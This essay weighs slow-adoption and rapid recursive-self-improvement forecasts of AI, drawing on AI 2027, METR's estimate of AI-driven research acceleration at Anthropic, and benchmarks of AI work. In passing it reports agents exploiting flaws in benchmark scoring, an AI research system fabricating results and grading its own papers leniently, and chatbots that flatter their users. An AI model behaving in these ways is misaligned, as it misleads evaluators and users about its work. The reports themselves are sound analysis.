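Some of the external limits are choices, though. Narayanan and Kapoor write that many limits on AI's power are external to it "and should be", so their forecast relies partly on governments and professions keeping safeguards that the two of them favour. A government that feared falling behind a rival might waive an approval process, but doctors would still need months to find out whether a tumour has come back.

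### Why they find no middle ground with *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* came out two weeks before the essay, and many people have since looked for a position between the two. Narayanan and Kapoor think this is surprisingly hard because the two accounts disagree about how technology changes society, so someone who combines parts of each may contradict themselves. For the same reason, they say that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong.

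When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they answered that it would look pretty much like 2025. They declined to describe 2035 or 2045, which the team considered a deficiency. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that people and institutions can still bring about very different futures, including the one in *AI 2027*.

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that some combinations of the two views make no sense. A superintelligence can't both override regulators and wait for their approval. But a person can consistently be unsure which will happen, as Ege Erdil is. The speed of change can also differ between industries without contradiction. AI could remake programming in three years and medicine in thirty, because programmers can test their work in minutes and release it without a clinical trial.

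Narayanan and Kapoor also explain why Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, "What 2026 looks like", predicted the technology well but its social effects badly. They argue that social effects come from complicated interactions between people and technology, which nobody can predict from the technology alone. For example, most observers did not foresee some of the harm from chatbots that flatter their users. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, but in September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor judged that this had not happened.

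Kokotajlo's record is also a problem for Narayanan and Kapoor. If he was good at predicting the technology, his forecast of automated AI research deserves some weight. And if social effects are so hard to predict, everyone should be less confident that they will take decades.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that AI could itself do the slow work of adoption. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues that automated AI research will lead to the superintelligence he expects by 2030. Such an AI would be expert at installing software, training staff and preparing regulatory applications. If he is right, much of the work in the middle two stages could go far faster.

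Narayanan and Kapoor answered a version of this in 2025 by pointing, as Evans does, to the engineers whom AI companies send to work with customers. OpenAI's engineers, for example, were working with the tractor maker John Deere, and directly with farmers, on uses such as personalised advice about pesticides. *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement*, a May 2026 essay, likewise suggests that many barriers will resist improvements in AI capabilities more than people often assume.

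The factory example suggests that the objection is only partly right. An AI in 1890 could have drawn up plans for a single-storey factory with a motor on every machine, which might have saved engineers many years of work. The owner would still have needed the money to build it and a reason to abandon a factory that worked. So AI that does the integrating should make "decades" too long an estimate for many kinds of office work, but a few years may not be enough for hospitals or power grids.

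A more radical objection is that a fully general AI would break the historical pattern. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) argues that if AI can do everything better than people, and does every job it is better at, then it will also take any new jobs it creates. Those jobs include managing other AIs, so people would not be doing the work of control that Narayanan and Kapoor expect of them.

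A prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, gives a reason to doubt one step of this argument. In 2016 he said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years. Narayanan's slides instead show radiology projected to grow for decades, and he adds that this doesn't seem to be due to any identified ability at which radiologists beat AI. Doing a task better is apparently not enough to take over the job, at least for a while. This is only one profession, and the projections could be wrong. Over a long enough period, competition would probably favour theahura's argument, but the argument gives no dates. Another critical essay, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035, but objects that AI may still change what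 it means to be human more than any earlier technology did.

The thesis may also be too weak to be wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call it a "very weak claim" and say that many readers find it almost tautological. Hardly anyone denies that many steps lie between a new model and a changed economy. Their prediction that these steps will take decades, even if AI improves itself, is much stronger, and agreeing with the weak claim is no reason to accept it.

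Narayanan and Kapoor make some testable predictions, including that AI will not meaningfully outperform teams of trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting contests, so there is no reason to think humans are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that forecasting isn't like chess, where huge amounts of computation give a machine a decisive advantage. They think good teams with simple software already get almost everything out of the available data. If AI beat such teams by a wide margin, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about forecasting, but their argument about adoption could still hold, because a hospital might still take ten years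 to reorganise.

The speed limits also don't slow down criminals. Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's case on jobs but not on safety. Replying to him in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) agree that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their argument about misuse depends instead on whether defenders can use AI as well as attackers can, and on how well society prepares. Someone could therefore accept everything they say about the economy and still expect serious harm soon.

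### What changed in 2026

In September 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that the AI community was nowhere close to recursive self-improvement. They had barely discussed it in the original essay because they thought it couldn't overcome the external limits. In a footnote, though, they wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this was more likely if self-improvement arrived. In his Seoul talk in July 2026, Narayanan stated that exception openly, but said he wasn't "particularly losing sleep over it".

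In November they announced a new research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put measuring progress towards self-improvement first among the lab's four research directions. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly but see a widening gap between tasks with checkable answers and open-ended ones.

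Kapoor's team had already run one test of this. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese version of a Nature news report, describes how the team gave an AI system the research questions behind two machine-learning papers, with six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each. The researchers who wrote the original papers scored its work two out of six for one paper and one out of six for the other. The system had run hundreds of experiments without getting stuck and had caught its own fabrications. But it settled on hypotheses too early, failed to backtrack when a method didn't work, and reviewed its own papers too leniently. Two papers are a small sample, and some researchers thought tighter controls on the system would fix part of the problem. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, found something similar in a different test, where the best AI attempts achieved 15% of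 the improvement that a human-devised training technique had produced.

AI can still speed up research a great deal without being able to do it alone. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports METR's estimate that help from AI accounts for 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. METR stressed that the estimate was very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned the study, redacted the most useful evidence. The estimate still makes "nowhere close" look too strong for late 2026, but the failed papers support Kapoor's view that fully automated open-ended research is a long way off.

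Kapoor and colleagues have changed their views on the economy less. They still say that human and organisational change will limit the pace more than progress in capabilities will, but they are more ambitious about addressing the limits. They now call identifying a bottleneck only the starting point. For clinical trials, they want to know what prevents testing by computer simulation and how regulators could change their procedures. If their lab succeeds, some of AI's benefits will arrive sooner than the original essay predicted.

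## The case for a rapid transition

People who expect a rapid transition focus on the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor call invention. AI already writes most of the code at Anthropic, and they expect it to run most of the experiments next and later to decide which ones are worth running. That would complete the feedback loop of recursive self-improvement, and after enough rounds AI companies would have systems that could do any white-collar job.

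The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, has developed this argument in the most detail, and people at the AI companies also make it. In June 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic argued that AI systems could soon be able to design, build and train better successors by themselves, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026). OpenAI has written that it sees "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in today's systems.

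They differ about how far the loop will go. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Anthropic thinks AI will most likely keep speeding up software engineering while people stay in control of research. The AI Futures Project expects that a company will stop needing human researchers during 2027. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought is in between. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) expects full automation of AI research sooner than he used to, but thinks it could "still go either way" whether progress would then keep accelerating.

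### From writing code to doing research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, uses internal data to support the first steps of the argument. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it counts lines of code and ignores their quality. But some of the work was clearly valuable. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the obscure debugging setting responsible in about two hours, which would normally have taken an engineer two or three days.

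Claude has also become very good at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster on average, and in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up.

In a more open-ended test, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A strong model does worse when a weak model supervises it than when it is given correct answers, and researchers try to close that gap. Two people closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined working time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result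 did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Claude is weaker at deciding what to work on. Anthropic tested this with 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. It showed models the work up to that point, and another copy of Claude judged whether the model or the person had proposed the better next step. The best model of November 2025 had the better proposal 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did 64% of the time. Anthropic picked moments when people had chosen badly, so the 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. The improvement over five months is more informative, though it comes from a single small test with Claude as the judge.

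Anthropic accepts that people still have better "research taste", the ability to choose problems, decide which results to trust and recognise a dead end. But it argues that AI research seldom depends on brilliant insights. Usually researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude can do much of that. A person who only has to set directions can also oversee far more projects.

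However, Wiblin argues in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that as AI takes over coding, coding becomes a smaller part of how staff at the AI companies spend their time, and automation of the messy work that remains could lag by many years. If a researcher spends half the week on code and AI does all of it instantly, the researcher can get at most twice as much done. Larger gains require AI to do some of the other half. Kapoor's team tested AI on that half by asking a system to write two whole papers, and the system settled on its hypotheses too early.

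### *AI 2027* and its record so far

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 3 April 2025), the best-known account of where this might lead, is a story about a fictional company called OpenBrain. In the story, personal assistants in mid-2025 are unreliable and few people use them, while coding agents start to change programming with much less publicity. During 2027 OpenBrain fully automates coding and goes on to build superintelligence.

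The group later added a note that 2027 had been the most likely single year for AGI, while their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster can think AGI is more likely to arrive in 2027 than in any other year and still think it will probably arrive later, because the later years combined are more likely than not.

In February 2026, team members Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They compared the actual change in each measure with the change predicted in the scenario. Progress on the numerical predictions was about 65% of the predicted pace. They revised this to about 75% in July as more data came in, and to 70% to 90% in August.

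The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%. Progress on METR's time horizons was almost exactly on pace by one reading and at 66% of the predicted pace by another, because the team had published a graph with an error. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. The team judged most of the non-numerical predictions to be on pace, including the prediction of assistants that few people used.

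Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions themselves, and the overall result depends on the method. Their headline figure puts progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, but they thought this was a worse indicator. They calculated that at 65% of the pace, the scenario's jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, they moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The predictions for 2025 could not test the scenario's most important claim, that AI research would speed up sharply once AI did most of it.

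### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The group's forecasts now draw on a mathematical simulation that the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* introduced in December 2025. The simulation tracks effective compute, the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If a better algorithm lets a company train the same model with half the chips, the company's effective compute doubles.

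The simulation passes through several milestones. An Automated Coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher is AI so capable that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than the best human experts at virtually all tasks, so it could automate all white-collar work. Each milestone is defined by what the AI can do, so a company could reach any of them without dismissing anyone.

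To predict when the Automated Coder will arrive, the group has to estimate how much effective compute it will need. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe three ways of doing this, using METR's time horizons, the AI companies' revenue, or "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. They prefer uplift and give a simple version of the calculation. In August Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers at the AI companies twice as fast, an uplift of 2. He thought the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If the doubling time were ten months instead, it would arrive in early 2030.

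In the next stage, the simulated AI's research taste improves with effective compute, and the AI replaces any researchers whose taste is worse than its own. Average taste therefore rises slowly while the AI is replacing only the weakest researchers, and faster once it surpasses most of them.

Research effort is then taste multiplied by the number of experiments the company can run. The simulation turns effort into better software with a standard equation from the economics of growth:

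growth rate of software efficiency = R ÷ S^β

R is research effort, S is software efficiency and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. As software improves, S^β rises, so the same research effort produces slower growth in S. But better software also makes AI systems better at research, which raises R. Progress accelerates if R rises faster than S^β.

Small changes in the assumptions can greatly change the forecast. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a February 2026 research note, points out that a single parameter could shift the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. That parameter sets whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier than the one before. This sensitivity is partly why the group added its other two methods in August. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three, but the group's members still disagreed,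 with medians from November 2027 to January 2030.

### What METR found at Anthropic

Until November 2026, outsiders had little evidence of how much AI was already speeding up a leading company's research, the most important quantity in this simulation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

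METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. METR included models that Anthropic never released, dating them from when most Anthropic employees could use them. It found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only uncertainty in the models' scores, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a detailed account of the assessment. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic's models may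 be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

In *dprkay's Shortform*, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart and found that the data also fit a one-off jump when Anthropic moved to its larger Mythos models, followed by progress at about 1.6 times the old rate. On that reading, some of the extra progress came from a single step that Anthropic might not be able to repeat every year.

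METR combined this index with evidence it could not publish and estimated an overall rate about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times). The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and some team members disagreed with it.

The cause is harder to establish than the speed. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, then a new kind of model. Progress could therefore have sped up without AI contributing to the research. METR was confident that faster growth in Anthropic's training compute did not explain the acceleration. It thought causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 about 80% of the acceleration came from AI.

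The interviews show how this could happen. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although some researchers saw "signs of life".

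The evidence that Anthropic redacted includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, which the company said could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an outsider who saw all of it might still be unsure.

Anthropic's own documents also suggest that it has likely sped up considerably. In August it said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but the private version of that report put the central estimate just below a twofold speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. The 80% attributed to AI is much less certain than the speedup itself, and the rapid-transition forecasts depend heavily on it.

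### What a 1.7-fold faster pace requires

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's two estimates and concluded that AI alone was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast (80 percent of a doubling, in proportional terms, is 2^0.8, or about 1.7). They stress that this is a much larger effect than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

Suppose a company normally gains ten points a year on a capability index, four from using more chips to train its models and six from better algorithms. This split is reasonable because *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% or 80% of progress. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so algorithmic progress depends on both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the labour multiplies algorithmic progress by only the square root of two, or about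 1.4.

If AI makes every researcher 1.7 times as productive, the six points from algorithms become about eight, because the square root of 1.7 is about 1.3. The company then gains just under twelve points in the year, only 18% faster than before.

For AI progress to go 1.7 times as fast, it would need seventeen points instead of ten. The chips still supply four, so the algorithms have to supply thirteen, about 2.2 times the usual six. That takes 2.2 squared, or nearly five, times as much research labour.

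Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, makes a similar calculation for a doubling of progress in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She estimates that a doubling needs four to nine times as much labour at first. The figure then rises, perhaps to about ten by now, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner. She compares this tenfold increase in labour to a bubble in which a researcher lives through ten days while one day passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve less, because they would have to co-ordinate.

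Anthropic's staff said something similar in October, reporting in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls, in which people voted with emoji, as very loose evidence. It had already criticised Anthropic's earlier surveys, and in May METR (2026) found that one of them provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, its framing and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's own study of developers, published in February, found a speed-up of only 4% to 20%. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part.

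Kokotajlo and his colleagues accept that employees probably overestimate their gains, but argue that a steady bias would distort the size of the reported gains more than their growth. In Anthropic's surveys, the reported speed-up rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. For that growth to be an illusion, staff would have had to become much worse at judging their own speed. This could have happened, because enthusiasm for coding agents grew enormously in the same months. More importantly, METR's main estimate is based on benchmark scores, which don't depend on how fast people think they work.

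A skeptic can also use Cotra's arithmetic. Someone who doesn't believe that AI has made Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive should conclude that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR guessed. The benchmark scores can't settle this, because they would look the same if most of the rise came from better training methods devised by people.

### Why the forecast moved to 2027

In August, even Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the boldest in the group, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November. Others were surprised too. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to the group, a 1.7-fold speed-up is five months ahead of *AI 2027*.

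On 10 November, all the update's authors forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They put the chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development substantially, although the authors urgently want companies and governments to slow it. METR's assessment was the biggest single reason they changed their minds, but they also tried several methods of calculating the date.

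| What the method extends or assumes | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| The recent rate of improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| Anthropic's data on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
| The extra speed-up from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple model by Davidson, assuming progress keeps accelerating | During 2027 |
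| The AI Futures Model, keeping only runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

These methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Several use data from Anthropic, and the first and last use versions of the same simulation. If Anthropic's recent progress was partly a one-off jump, most of the dates in the table are too early.

The February 2027 result needs particular care because the group got it by running its existing simulation many times and keeping only the runs that matched METR's estimate. Fewer than 4% of Kokotajlo's runs matched, and in those, as would be expected, AI was already advancing unusually fast. When the group also required the speed-up in May 2026 to be only 1.2-fold, the forecast date moved later.

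When a forecaster sees something that the simulation made very unlikely, either the simulation or the measurement may be wrong. METR's lower estimate of 1.4, with 80% of it due to AI, would mean an AI speed-up of about 1.3, which is the top of Greenblatt's range and would have surprised far fewer people. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong in their simulation and could not reach strong conclusions, but they have a good reason to suspect it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project moved its date for automated coding three to five years later, largely because it now expected less help from AI before coding was fully automated. METR's estimate is direct evidence against that assumption. It justifies an earlier date, but a 2027 date is justified only if METR's central figures are about right and the trend continues for another year.

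### Whether the loop would keep accelerating

Davidson divides the feedback loop into three links. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Weakness in any link could stop progress from accelerating.

Suppose a company has just doubled its software efficiency, and the next doubling will take three times as much research because the easy ideas have gone. If the company's better AI does research four times as fast as before, the next doubling takes three-quarters as long as the last. If the AI does research only twice as fast, the next doubling takes one and a half times as long. AI speeds up the research in both cases, but progress accelerates only in the first.

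METR's findings changed Davidson's mind most about the first link. AI labour had grown much more than he would have expected from about two years' worth of progress on the index.

The second link, from labour to total effort, depends on computing power. Researchers with AI assistants might have forty good ideas in a morning but only enough chips to test five. Some people think extra labour barely helps unless computing power also grows faster. Anthropic's experience counts against this extreme view, since its progress sped up while the growth of its training compute did not. Davidson thinks a moderate version is still very plausible, in which a shortage of chips would cap progress at several times today's pace. It may also be possible to see the value of some algorithms only in very large training runs, and more ideas can't substitute for those runs.

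Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against limits that would take effect almost immediately. But METR was not confident, and Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell how well that analysis supports METR's conclusion. Anthropic accepts that progress could level off, perhaps because chips or electricity run short, or because training can't produce good research judgement. It considers this unlikely, mainly because the capabilities it can measure have not levelled off yet.

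New ideas get harder to find, which affects the last link. The number of human researchers still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more and more just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra considers this demanding, but she thinks a reasonable default is to expect improving AI to speed researchers up further. If the acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. One year of data from one company can't show whether the acceleration will compound, because the harder ideas and tighter limits on computing would come later.

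Davidson thinks automating AI research would make progress much faster even if progress did not keep accelerating. A steady threefold speed-up, for example, would fit six years of ordinary progress into two. The forecast of a rapid transition therefore doesn't depend on continued acceleration, although the most dramatic versions do.

### From automated research to automated offices

Top-Expert-Dominating AI would still have to diffuse. If a company had it in December 2027, the AI would be better than any accountant, lawyer or manager, but the company's customers would still face many of the delays that Evans, Narayanan and Kapoor describe.

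Anthropic's own case for rapid change includes an example of the problem. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a cyber-defence project, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in important software. Patching vulnerabilities then replaced finding them as the slowest step in defending the software. This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would predict.

AI that was better than any expert could write most of the patches too. New firms could also use it, and Evans's account of slow change is weakest for them. Anthropic imagines companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or more, even if people still direct the research. If such a firm sold audits at a tenth of the usual price, its established rivals would have to respond quickly or lose clients. Competition of this kind is the most convincing reply to the historical argument for slow adoption. It applies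 best to services that customers can buy online and check easily, and much less to hospitals or courts.

The step from AI research to office work therefore has less evidence behind it than the step from coding to research. Anthropic's experience shows what can happen at a company whose staff know the technology better than almost anyone, want to use it, and can change their own tools without asking a regulator. A hospital has none of those advantages, and if an AI system fails in caring for a patient, the hospital can't start again as a researcher can after a failed experiment.

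## Whether success on well-defined tasks extends to whole jobs

The two camps mostly accept the same test scores but disagree about what the scores imply for jobs. If a model can finish a programming task that takes an expert several days, many people on the rapid side conclude that it will soon do a programmer's job, and later most other desk jobs. A moderate such as Evans distinguishes the task from the job, and would add that whoever set the test had already decided what needed doing.

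Much of this argument is about a METR graph that shows the length of the tasks AI can complete rising steeply over time. The AI Futures Project has called the test behind it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticises how people share the graph online to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

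### How METR measures time horizons

METR pays skilled people to attempt a task and times them. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score the answers. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR averages the times of those who succeeded, then gives an AI agent six attempts at the same task. Reviewers check for runs in which the agent exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.

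METR then fits a curve, which has roughly this form:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When a task is as long as the horizon, t ÷ h equals 1 and the chance of success is one half. METR also reports the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is much shorter. If k is 1, for example, that length is a quarter of h.

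A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The even odds of success at that length are an average across tasks, so the odds on a particular task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

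METR has had to keep adding harder tasks. METR (2026) reported that its January 2026 set had 228 tasks, 31 of which took people eight hours or longer. By May that set was also too easy for the best models, and METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

### What another year of the trend would give

Using a new and harder set of tasks, Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours, up from about an hour in March 2025. They estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in another year, reaching roughly 270 hours, or nearly seven 40-hour working weeks, in November 2027. The rise from one hour to 27 took about 20 months, an average of one doubling every 4.2 months. At that slower rate, the horizon would reach just under 200 hours, or about five working weeks, by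 the same date.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that the human times in the new set are mostly estimates, presumably because paying experts to spend weeks on a test is expensive. The LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low.

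An error that size would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. A factor of 2.3 is only about four months of progress at the current rate, though, so it hardly affects a forecast for 2030. ErnestScribbler couldn't test a more worrying possibility, that more skilled people did METR's harder tasks. If so, the doubling time could be wrong as well.

The difficulty of a task for AI also doesn't rise steadily with the time it takes people. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold rise. This makes some of the early progress on the graph less impressive than it looks, but it doesn't apply to the progress since March 2025, because models had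 already passed the 30-minute mark by then.

METR warns against reading its graph as a forecast about jobs. The people it times are new to the code. Someone who has worked on a program for years might do in an hour what takes a newcomer a day, so a task that METR rates at 27 hours could take a regular employee far less time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it assessed the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring. Code can pass every test, for example, and still be too badly organised for anyone else to maintain.

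A 50% success rate is also too low for a job like accounting, where no company would keep someone who closed the books correctly in only half the months of the year. The 80% horizon has grown at a similar rate, which gives some support to people who extrapolate the trend, but METR can't measure a 99% horizon accurately without many more short tasks.

### Tests that look more like office work

OpenAI designed *GDPval* (2025) to cover a much wider range of work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, whose members together earn $3 trillion a year in the United States. Each task takes an experienced professional seven hours on average and results in a familiar work product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation. An expert in the field compares the model's version with a professional's without knowing which is which, as Epoch AI describes.

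*GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) reports that GPT-5.2 beat or tied with the professionals in 70.9% of comparisons in December 2025. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, has published more recent results that compare models' GDPval work with other models' work. Claude Opus 5.5 leads its ranking with 1,866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1,857. These are Elo ratings, the system used in chess, and a nine-point gap means the leader would win only about 51% of comparisons between the two. Because the ranking compares models with each other, it doesn't measure how much further they have pulled ahead of people.

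Before a model starts a GDPval task, somebody has to decide that the client needs a spreadsheet, find the right files and write clear instructions. Jobs include that work too, so a score of 70.9% on the tasks does not by itself mean the end of many jobs. At the small company that closes its monthly accounts with a model, the accountant might spend two days discovering that the warehouse has recorded a delivery twice, and ten minutes correcting the spreadsheet. A test that begins with the correct delivery records would leave out most of her work.

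Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* includes some of that mess. Its 91 tasks belong to four business projects, each lasting several weeks, and the model has to search thousands of files for what it needs. Some requirements are scattered across several documents. The model passes or fails each item on a task's checklist, and Artificial Analysis also compares the quality of its analysis and presentation with other models'.

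The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that when the test came out in June 2026, the best model, Claude Fable 5, satisfied the whole checklist on only 3% of tasks. On 31 of the 91 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Requiring the whole checklist is a harsh standard, since a good consultant might also miss one item on a long list, and a report with one omission can still be useful. By late November, models released since July held all fifteen of the top places in the ranking, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 first at a rating of 1,811. These ratings again compare models with each other, so they show that the 3% is out of date but don't give the current figure.

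The model also has an advantage over an employee because it does each task separately, without carrying over its earlier submissions. An employee who misreads the client's aims in the first week might waste the whole project, but a mistake by the model that week doesn't spoil the report in the fifth.

### Putting AI in charge of a business

Mistakes do build up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation by the startup Andon Labs in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine for a simulated year. It has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and keep the machine stocked, and its score is the money it has at the end. In February 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000, up from about $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.5 a few months earlier. Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000. The best models in February were making about an eighth of that, though newer models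 have had most of a year to close the gap.

The AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, runs models on the real internet instead of in a simulation. Several models each get a computer, share a group chat and pursue an open-ended goal while the public watches. In 2025, with some human help, they raised about $2,000 for charity and organised a gathering in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended. This is more than a cynic would have expected from the models of early 2025, though the goal for the gathering was 100 people. Results from models that old are weak evidence of what current ones would do.

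In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco, and gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and deals with suppliers, while human attendants greet customers and restock the shelves. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes a shop that looked like any other boutique "with mediocre home decor".

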